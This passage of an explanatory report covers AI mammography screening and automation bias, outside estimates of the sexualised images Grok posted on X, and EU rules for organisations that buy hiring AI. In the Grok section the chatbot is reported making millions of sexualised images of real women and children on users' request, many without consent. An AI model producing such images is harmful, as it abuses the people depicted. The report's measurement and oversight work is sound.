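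The rise in the catch rate was significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and little from fewer interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its catch rate would still have been 78.4%.

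If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, finding them should have prevented about 76 interval cancers. The actual difference was about 11, and even a 35% reduction would have been only about 33. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding a cancer early may save a life if it would have surfaced later, but treating one that would never have surfaced only harms the patient.

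The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive cancer. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The next round of screening could help assess overdiagnosis, because if the AI found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group.

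Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in only 37 cases (31%). If the Swedish cases were similar, even radiologists who never overlooked a visible sign would have prevented only about a third of interval cancers, which makes a 12% reduction larger than it first appears.

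### Clearing images without a radiologist

Automatically clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 7 in MASAI, with no radiologist reading them, would have saved about two-thirds of the readings left in the AI group but missed the six cancers found at those scores. At 50 examinations an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each of these cancers they found. If a reading costs $10 (an invented figure), then by the earlier cost formula, reading these examinations is worthwhile only if finding a cancer is worth more than about $50,000. Many programmes would put the value higher than that.

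Besides looking for tumours, readers respond to symptoms that women report. Of the 440 women called back with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme that automatically cleared images with these scores would need another way to respond to symptoms.

A Spanish study tried automatic clearing with the same version of Transpara on 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cases the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but call-backs rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000, so each extra cancer came with about six extra false alarms, compared with about one for every 11 extra cancers in MASAI. The Spanish increase in detection is a net figure, so the software may still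 have cleared some women whose cancers a radiologist would have found.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) counted such losses directly. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that predicts cancer risk over the next year, to 114,229 mammograms that radiologists at one American centre had already read.

| Images cleared by Mirai | Cancers among them | Of these, found by radiologists at the time |
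|---|---|---|
| 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 75% | 223 | 141 |

At the lower threshold, the software would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found for about every 1,370 images it cleared. At the higher threshold, it would have missed one more for about every 400 additional images it cleared. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists with fewer images to read might find some of the cancers they now miss. Nobody knows what share they would find, but if it were 30%, the lower threshold would cause no net loss in cancers found and the higher one would cause a net loss of 121.

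A Dutch team let software decide a case only when its uncertainty was low, which resembles the review band in the pharmacy example. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the test on 41,469 old examinations. The software estimated both the chance of cancer and its own uncertainty. It decided 38% of cases alone, including some call-backs, and left the rest to two radiologists. Detection was almost unchanged, at 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations compared with 6.7. The method would have saved slightly less work than MASAI did, because it removed both readings for a minority of women, while MASAI removed one reading for most.

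### How a wrong suggestion affects radiologists

Keeping a radiologist helps only if that person can still find what the AI overlooks. Automation bias, or too much trust in the AI's suggestions, could cause the radiologist to miss it too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers examined the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The readers were from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and had a median of 14 years in the job, according to *Automation bias in action*. The AI was a commercial product from Lunit, and cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

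The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently with AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, compared with 21% without it. It seems the readers could dismiss a wrong mark but were reassured by the absence of one.

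The effect may be a different size in ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, and the AI had missed more than a third of those. All the readers also did the round without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

An earlier experiment found that wrong suggestions could also mislead radiologists directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

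Lång and colleagues, who designed MASAI, tried to use this bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them look harder. As a precaution, radiologists first read each image without the marks and then switched them on. Lång and colleagues concluded in the interim analysis that the AI had not caused harmful bias, since false alarms had not increased. But false alarms don't indicate whether low scores led radiologists to overlook cancers, and the later interval-cancer results are better evidence on that point.

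A rough calculation suggests why a strong bias might do little damage overall. Suppose the radiologists in MASAI found only 39% of visible cancers with scores of 1 to 7, when they would have found 71% without AI. They found six such cancers, so there would have been about 15 in total, and without AI they would have found about 11. The low scores would then have led them to miss about five more cancers among 40,000 women. Even with any such misses, 41 more cancers had been found in the AI group than in the control group at that stage. With a less accurate AI, more cancers would get low scores and the same bias would do more harm.

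### New versions and other machines

The trial tested one version of Transpara on one model of X-ray machine at a single centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. Software can change several times in that time, so the best evidence on missed cancers usually concerns an old version.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version scored 93.5% of the cancers found by screening as 10, up from 87.1%, so more of these cancers would get two readers in a programme like MASAI. But both versions scored only about 45% of interval cancers as 10, so the update may do little to help find the cancers that radiologists already miss.

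Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can test new versions of the AI against the known outcomes. This is much faster than running another trial and would show which cancers got a lower score after an update, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores and marks.

Different equipment or a different population can also shift the scores. The manufacturer had calibrated Transpara to give about 10% of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% got that score in MASAI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI was run at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

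If a new machine raised the share of 10s to 20%, radiologists would soon notice the extra work. If it lowered the share to 3%, their workload would fall slightly and more scans with cancer would get only one reader, perhaps without anyone noticing. A programme can guard against this by checking the share of each score every week and having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring images. Both checks give results long before interval cancers appear.

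### What women are told

Women were told about the MASAI study in their invitation letters and in text-message reminders, which linked to a website in Swedish and English. They could decline to take part at the appointment and get ordinary double reading instead, and 172 of 106,106 (0.2%) did. The Swedish ethics authority did not require written consent, and the women did not learn whether the AI had assessed their images.

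The low refusal rate is weak evidence that women approve of the AI, because refusing took some effort and a radiologist read every image anyway. Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch study, says that surveys find positive attitudes to AI in screening, but that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The MASAI design meets that preference, but automatic clearing does not, because no radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI clears.

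A trial has to tell participants things that a routine programme might leave out. In the Capital Region of Denmark, software has decided whether one or two radiologists read a routine screening mammogram since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. An invitation that mentions only "AI support" would be accurate for that programme, but also for one where no radiologist looks at most images. The invitation could make the difference clear to women by stating how many radiologists would read their mammogram and whether software could clear it alone.

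## Measuring Grok's images from outside the company

In the Swedish screening trial, researchers had every mammogram and could follow up the women afterwards. People who measure another company's AI system from outside see only the outputs that become public, and the company controls how they can collect those outputs and can cut off their access. Several groups worked under these conditions in early 2026, when they tried to count the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had posted on X.

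Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and also owned X at the time. Users could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok posted the altered image as a public reply. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in swimwear. On 8 or 9 January, X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and about a week later it announced a block on showing real people in revealing clothing.

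### What outsiders can collect

In late 2025 a team at Delft University of Technology asked X for data on Grok under the Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access, and X refused. The team instead created ten accounts and used them to load Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026 (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). The team collected about two million conversations, 51,477 of which included an image made by Grok. The researchers accept that collecting the data this way probably broke X's rules.

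Each visit returned the latest 20 or so conversations, however busy the site was, so busy periods are under-represented. If abuse comes in bursts, the study's estimate is too low. Giving more weight to visits made when posts were arriving quickly would correct this.

Deleted images are harder to correct for. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, and users or X may have removed some of them because they were harmful. In the other 50,041 conversations, the researchers confirmed 1,526 cases (3.05%) in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it. If every conversation with missing images was also such a case, the share across all conversations would be 5.8%.

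Collecting the data can also have legal consequences. In 2023, Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that tested OpenAI's reporting form, over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, later sued to stop the US government from detaining and deporting him over his work on online safety. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed that case in September. Another group, AlgorithmWatch, reports that X blocked its research on AI-generated sexual images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

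### From 20,000 images to three million

The best-known estimate is in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It puts the total at about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

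| Category | In the sample of 20,000 | Scaled up to all images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 |

An AI model sorted the images. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%, and people checked all the images labelled as showing children. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the whole sample as "manually reviewed", but that seems true only of the images of children, so the figure of three million rests mainly on the model's labels.

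The published figures imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so scaling up means multiplying the sample's count by 231. This total is consistent with the separate count of 4.4 million that Conger and colleagues got from the analytics company Tweet Binder for a period two days shorter. The estimate depends on the total as much as on the sample, so if the total were 10% too high, the estimate would be too high by about 300,000.

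Sampling error is proportionally much smaller for the larger category. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% range for the category's share is 64.3% to 65.6%, or about 30,000 images either side of three million. For images of children, of which the sample contained 101, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A figure such as 23,338 therefore looks far more precise than it is, and "about 20,000 to 30,000" would have been a better summary.

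### Correcting the count for classifier errors

These ranges assume that every label is right. To correct a count, researchers multiply it by precision (the share of flags that are right) and divide it by the catch rate. If both are 95%, the errors cancel out and the estimate stays at three million. But an F1 score of 95% could also come from a precision of 90.5% and a catch rate of 100%, which would lower the estimate to 2.7 million, or from a precision of 100% and a catch rate of 90.5%, which would raise it to 3.3 million. The possible error from the model is about ten times the error from sampling, and the F1 score alone does not show whether the count is too high or too low.

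A hand check of both flagged and unflagged images would narrow this down. Suppose, with invented results, that people checked 500 images at random from each group:

| Model's label | Images | Sexualised, according to people | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised | 12,995 | 460 of 500 (92%) | 11,955 |
| Not sexualised | 7,005 | 15 of 500 (3%) | 210 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 12,165 |

The corrected share is 60.8%, which scales up to 2.81 million images. The standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance, is about 158 images for the check of flagged images, 53 for the check of unflagged ones and 69 for drawing the original 20,000. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard error of about 180. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% range of 353 images either way in the sample, or 2.73 to 2.89 million after scaling up.

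In this example, the original three million lies outside the corrected range, even though the model classified 94% of the images correctly. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the flagged images, so any additional checks should focus on them. Checking 2,000 flagged images instead of 500 would reduce the margin from about 82,000 images to 53,000.

### Why rare categories need more checking

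False alarms can outnumber real cases when a category is rare, as in the earlier example with 100,000 outputs. About 19,900 images in CCDH's sample were not sexualised images of children. If a model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of them, it would produce about 100 false cases, about as many as the 101 that CCDH reported. Scaled up, those errors would add about 23,000 to the estimated number of sexualised images of children.

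Checking every flagged image by hand, as CCDH reportedly did, removes most of these false alarms but none of the misses, so the corrected figure may be too low. Reviewers also have to guess ages from pictures, and some of their guesses will be too high and others too low.

The Delft study gives real figures for the same problem. The open model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations, and a person reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526. Without that check, the reported share would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%. The model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but this would have inflated the estimate by 73%. The same false-alarm rate would have inflated CCDH's count of all sexualised images by only about 1%, because most of the images in that sample were sexualised.

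Fontana and colleagues also argue that the model missed few cases, because it caught about 98% of them in a test on 200 conversations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because half of the test conversations came from the 2,643 that the model had flagged and half from the 47,398 that it had not, so each unflagged one represented many more. The result means that the model missed about one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If it missed one in 100 of all the unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, the share of cases would rise to 4%, and the real catch rate would be about 76%. One miss is too few to establish the real catch rate, but a check of several thousand unflagged conversations would.

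### Why AI Forensics got a different result

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published its analysis before CCDH did. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images, not filtered by content, that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether the person wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether the image showed a public figure.

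| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Main category | Sexualised | Minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | 53% |
| Hand checks | Images of likely children | 100 images, plus those of people who looked 18 or younger |
| Sexualised or minimally dressed minors found | 101 | 30, all female |
| Scaled up to a total | Yes | No |

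A manual check of 100 images confirmed the main shares, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it could have revealed only a large error. Gemini judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people aged 18 or younger. Reviewers checked this rarer category more thoroughly, examining the images by hand, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

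The gap between 53% and 65% is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error for each figure is less than one percentage point. The difference in dates explains some of it. About 95% of the images in CCDH's period date from 31 December onwards, after Musk's post, while six of AI Forensics' eight days were before the post. The definitions also differ, so a fully dressed person in a sexual pose would count only for CCDH, while a drawing of a person in a bikini might count only for AI Forensics.

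Both results could be exactly right. Suppose that 50% of images showed minimal attire before 31 December and 60% did afterwards, and that in both periods another 5% were sexualised in other ways. In a sample with 70% of its images from the earlier days, 53% would show minimal attire. In a sample almost entirely from the later days, about 65% would be sexualised. Bouchaud does not give the number of images from each day, which would help to test this explanation.

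The New York Times' estimate supports the view that definitions matter more than sample size. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which comes to about 43% of all images. The two results are close when only women are counted, although the Times' sample is 26 times as large.

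The Delft study's 3.05% counts only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. It would have been below 65% in early January too, so it does not show that abuse fell from 65% to 3% after X's restrictions. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) allows a better comparison because it uses the same measure twice. It reports that the share in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. That fall may not be due to better safeguards alone, because verified users made 22% of the images before X began charging for the feature and virtually all of them afterwards.

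### The company's response and the criticisms

Musk argued that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal" and that unexpected results could come from "adversarial hacking", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without any tricks. X said on 14 January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Reports the next morning suggested that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed X's new measures but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January.

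All these statements came before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, so none of them is a response to it. X and xAI did not respond when the New York Times asked for comment. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had since taken over xAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about safety. X replied with a long statement about protecting children (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The company could test the outside estimates far more easily than anyone else, because it has the requests, the deleted images and the true total.

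The most important criticism of CCDH's method is that it does not establish whether people consented to the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at users' requests. CCDH's total therefore combines altered photos of real people with images of invented ones. It would also include bikini pictures that people requested of themselves, probably including Musk's. The three million figure is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or images made without consent. Red Hot Cyber's phrase "sexually explicit images" is also too strong for a category that includes ordinary swimwear.

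Requests give some evidence about consent. In the Delft study, users presented themselves as the person in the picture in 57 of the 1,526 requests and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. This suggests that most of these images were non-consensual, although a user can lie about being the person shown, and someone else may have agreed to the picture.

### What to publish and what to withhold

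An outside group should publish enough for a reader to redo its calculation. For the sample, that means the dates, the number of images from each day, how the group found them, how many it could not retrieve and the source of any total. It should also publish the exact question it asked the model, as the Delft team did in an online repository. Separate counts for nudity, underwear, swimwear and sexual poses would let readers apply their own definition.

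AI Forensics' later policy brief describes the *Grok Unleashed* data differently in two places. *Grok Unleashed* covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for images, but the brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images. The brief also changes "18 years old or younger" to "under 18", which leaves out 18-year-olds. Neither change affects the 53%, but both could mislead someone who reads only the brief.

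The group should report the number of false alarms and misses for each category, not just a single F1 score. It should also state who checked which images and how often the reviewers agreed. In the Delft test, three people labelled the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. Only one person then checked the 2,643 flagged conversations, to spare others from disturbing material. That is reasonable as long as readers know about it.

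The same disclosure should cover funding and disputes. AI Forensics names Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight Foundation as its funders. The Delft study had a grant from the Dutch Research Council and a gift from Google, which competes with xAI. One of its authors also had support from the European Commission, which is investigating X. CCDH campaigns against online harm and has been in court with Musk. These ties and disputes give readers a reason to want the full method, though they don't make an estimate wrong.

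Researchers should not publish the images or their web addresses. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 images of children were still public on 15 January (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*), and that some images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. A list of links would lead people to images of the victims. Successful requests can also show people how to make abusive images. The Delft team therefore described types of request without publishing the full conversations, whereas AI Forensics quoted several requests word for word.

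Withholding this material makes the labels harder to verify, but a group can let an independent reviewer confidentially relabel a random sample of adult images. Suspected images of children should go only to bodies with legal authority to handle them. AI Forensics sent such material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of child sexual abuse images.

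## Duties of organisations that use another company's AI

The researchers who counted Grok's images had no contract with xAI and could not make it share data. An organisation that buys an AI system can at least question the seller before paying, and European Union law will soon require the seller to answer some of those questions. The same law gives the buyer duties towards the people the system assesses.

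Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys software that scores each one from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the applications in order of score and choose whom to interview. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban.

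### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review lists education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the other uses with the December 2027 start date. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

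Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had come out and the rest were still in development. Until they appear, software companies have to work out for themselves what effective oversight of a hiring tool would involve.

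The date the retailer buys its system may matter as much as the date the duties begin. Under the transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties apply to a system that was already on the market or in use only if its design later changes significantly. A retailer that installs its software in 2027 and never changes its design significantly could therefore stay outside the new rules for years. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists systems intended for public authorities separately, and the EU's data-protection law already applies to everyone.

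### What the provider must tell the employer

The provider has to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include:

- the system's intended purpose, and known circumstances in which using it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the accuracy the provider measured, the metrics it used, and anything foreseeable that could lower that accuracy
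- the measures for human oversight, including technical aids for interpreting the output
- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the maintenance and software updates the system needs.

The list doesn't include the weights or the source code, so the retailer will still have only black-box access. Some other items, such as how well the system works for particular groups of people, are due only "when appropriate". A retailer worried about discrimination against older applicants should ask for this information in the contract.

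A single accuracy figure can also mislead, as it did for Facebook's moderation software. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are suitable, the software shortlists 1,000, and the provider truthfully reports an accuracy of 90%. The software has then shortlisted 500 unsuitable applicants and left out 500 of the 1,000 suitable ones. The retailer needs to know what share of suitable applicants the software shortlists, but the provider can choose to report a different metric.

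No independent party has to check the figure before the sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, although the Commission can later require outside assessment. The retailer could do a modest check of its own by running a few hundred old applications through the software and comparing the scores with its recruiters' judgments.

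### What oversight has to make possible

Article 14 mostly concerns design, requiring the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. In the retailer's software, this might mean a screen that explains a low score, a button that moves an applicant up the list and a way to turn the ranking off.

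Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because awareness may not change what people do. The British radiologists who overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked presumably knew that software makes mistakes. A provider could arguably meet the requirement by adding a warning to the retailer's screen, even if the warning didn't make recruiters more careful.

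Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For hiring, the article does not specify how many people should review a decision or whether every decision needs human review.

### The employer's own duties

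The retailer's duties are in Article 26. The table applies the main ones, from the European Commission's *Article 26*, to the example.

| Duty | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the scores only for the purpose that the provider describes |
| Assign overseers | Choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
| Check the input | Make sure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
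| Monitor | Watch how the system works, and report problems |
| Keep logs | Store the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Inform workers | Tell affected staff and their representatives before using the system at the workplace |
| Inform applicants | Tell them that they are subject to the system |

The duty in the last row matters most here because an outside applicant is not yet a worker. Under that duty, the retailer must disclose that it uses the system, but does not have to disclose the applicant's score or how closely recruiters follow it.

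If the retailer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the retailer must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, the retailer must immediately inform first the provider and then the regulator. The act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage. Unlawful discrimination against women in the ranking could therefore be a serious incident.

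But the retailer can report only what it notices. If recruiters look only at the top of the list, they won't see the women whom the software ranked too low. The retailer's duty is to monitor the software according to the provider's instructions, so if those don't mention auditing a sample of low-scoring applicants, the retailer could follow them fully and still miss the discrimination.

Before first use, a public hospital that bought the same software would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, describe the human oversight and send the results to the regulator. Private employers are generally exempt unless they provide public services.

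The retailer could also take on the provider's duties by accident. If it asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applications instead of buying hiring software, it would change the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The retailer would then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to document and test it. The chatbot's maker would have to help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If it had, the retailer would have to vouch for a model it could not examine, with no right to the maker's help.

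### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

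Under European data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the retailer's rejections would still count as "solely" automated if a recruiter just clicked "confirm" on each one. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

It also matters which applicants the recruiters consider. If they carefully assess the 500 highest-ranked applications but never open the other 9,500, the software has in practice rejected those 9,500 applicants without any human involvement.

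The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

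The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If they had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it made no decision, the agency would not have had to explain the score to the customer. The lender could not have explained it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Many companies that buy AI also can't explain its results because they don't know how it produces them.

Hiring software may differ from SCHUFA's scoring, which SCHUFA ran as its own business. If a software company scores applications only on the retailer's instructions, the retailer would usually remain legally responsible. But the court's reasoning still makes it risky for the retailer to rely on a recruiter's signature if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking.

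The court did not set a percentage for relying "strongly" on a score. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove strong reliance, because recruiters might reach the same decisions as good software on their own. The retailer could test this by hiding the scores on a random sample of applications. Suppose recruiters agree with the software in 98% of cases when they see the score and in 80% when they don't. The score then seems to change about 18 decisions in every 100. No court has adopted this test, but it would be better evidence than a policy stating that recruiters are free to disagree.

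### Explaining a score when the method is secret

A second judgment, from February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it cited trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

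The retailer can give this kind of explanation without access to the model's internals. It could resubmit an application with one detail changed and report, for example, that a second year of shop experience would have raised the score from 54 to 71, and that recruiters interviewed everyone who scored above 65. However, changing one detail at a time can miss effects that depend on several details together, and an applicant told about shop experience may never learn that a gap in employment mattered more.

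The court ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A regulator or judge may therefore see how the software works even when the applicant does not. But this happens only if an applicant complains, and few people will complain about a ranking they don't know about. The notice that Article 26 requires could make complaints more likely.

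### US guidance on models that banks buy

American bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem in lending, where a bank may rely on a vendor's credit model without access to its code. Their 2011 guidance, as IBM summarises it, advised banks on other ways to validate a model when they had limited access, and on testing its results at their own bank. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter, less prescriptive text.

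The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology. It still describes sound practice as understanding the model's design and development data and comparing its outputs with later outcomes. Where a bank can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, it may compare the model with others or use interpretability measures. So outcome monitoring can make up for some of the missing inspection, but the guidance doesn't treat it as a full substitute.

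The guidance is also much weaker than the AI Act. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following the guidance, which is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use these technologies.

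Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners had already begun asking banks about vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*).

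Outcome monitoring leaves out people the software wrongly rejects, because a bank sees repayment only from customers it lends to, and the retailer sees job performance only from applicants it hires. An audit sample is cheaper for the retailer, which could have recruiters interview some low-scoring applicants, than for a bank, which could lose money by lending to low-scoring customers.

### Britain's public register of algorithms

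Britain's central government departments must publish a record, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The duty also covers many public bodies attached to departments. Each record gives a short description for general readers, followed by details of the supplier, the data, the risks, how often staff use the tool, what people review and how someone can appeal.

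These fields cover human review more directly than the notice the retailer must give its applicants. If a department used the retailer's software to choose whom to interview, then unsuccessful applicants, journalists and rival suppliers could read how the recruiters were supposed to use the scores. The standard doesn't apply to private companies, and departments may leave out sensitive information.

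Departments were slow to use the register. The government made its use mandatory for them in February 2024, as government policy rather than by law. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement began. Several departments published records in the following weeks, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee said in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January.

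Readers cannot calculate the compliance rate from that count without knowing how many tools should have been on the register. An outsider could roughly estimate the rate by searching public contracts for AI products and checking how many of those products have a record.

### Green's objection to required oversight

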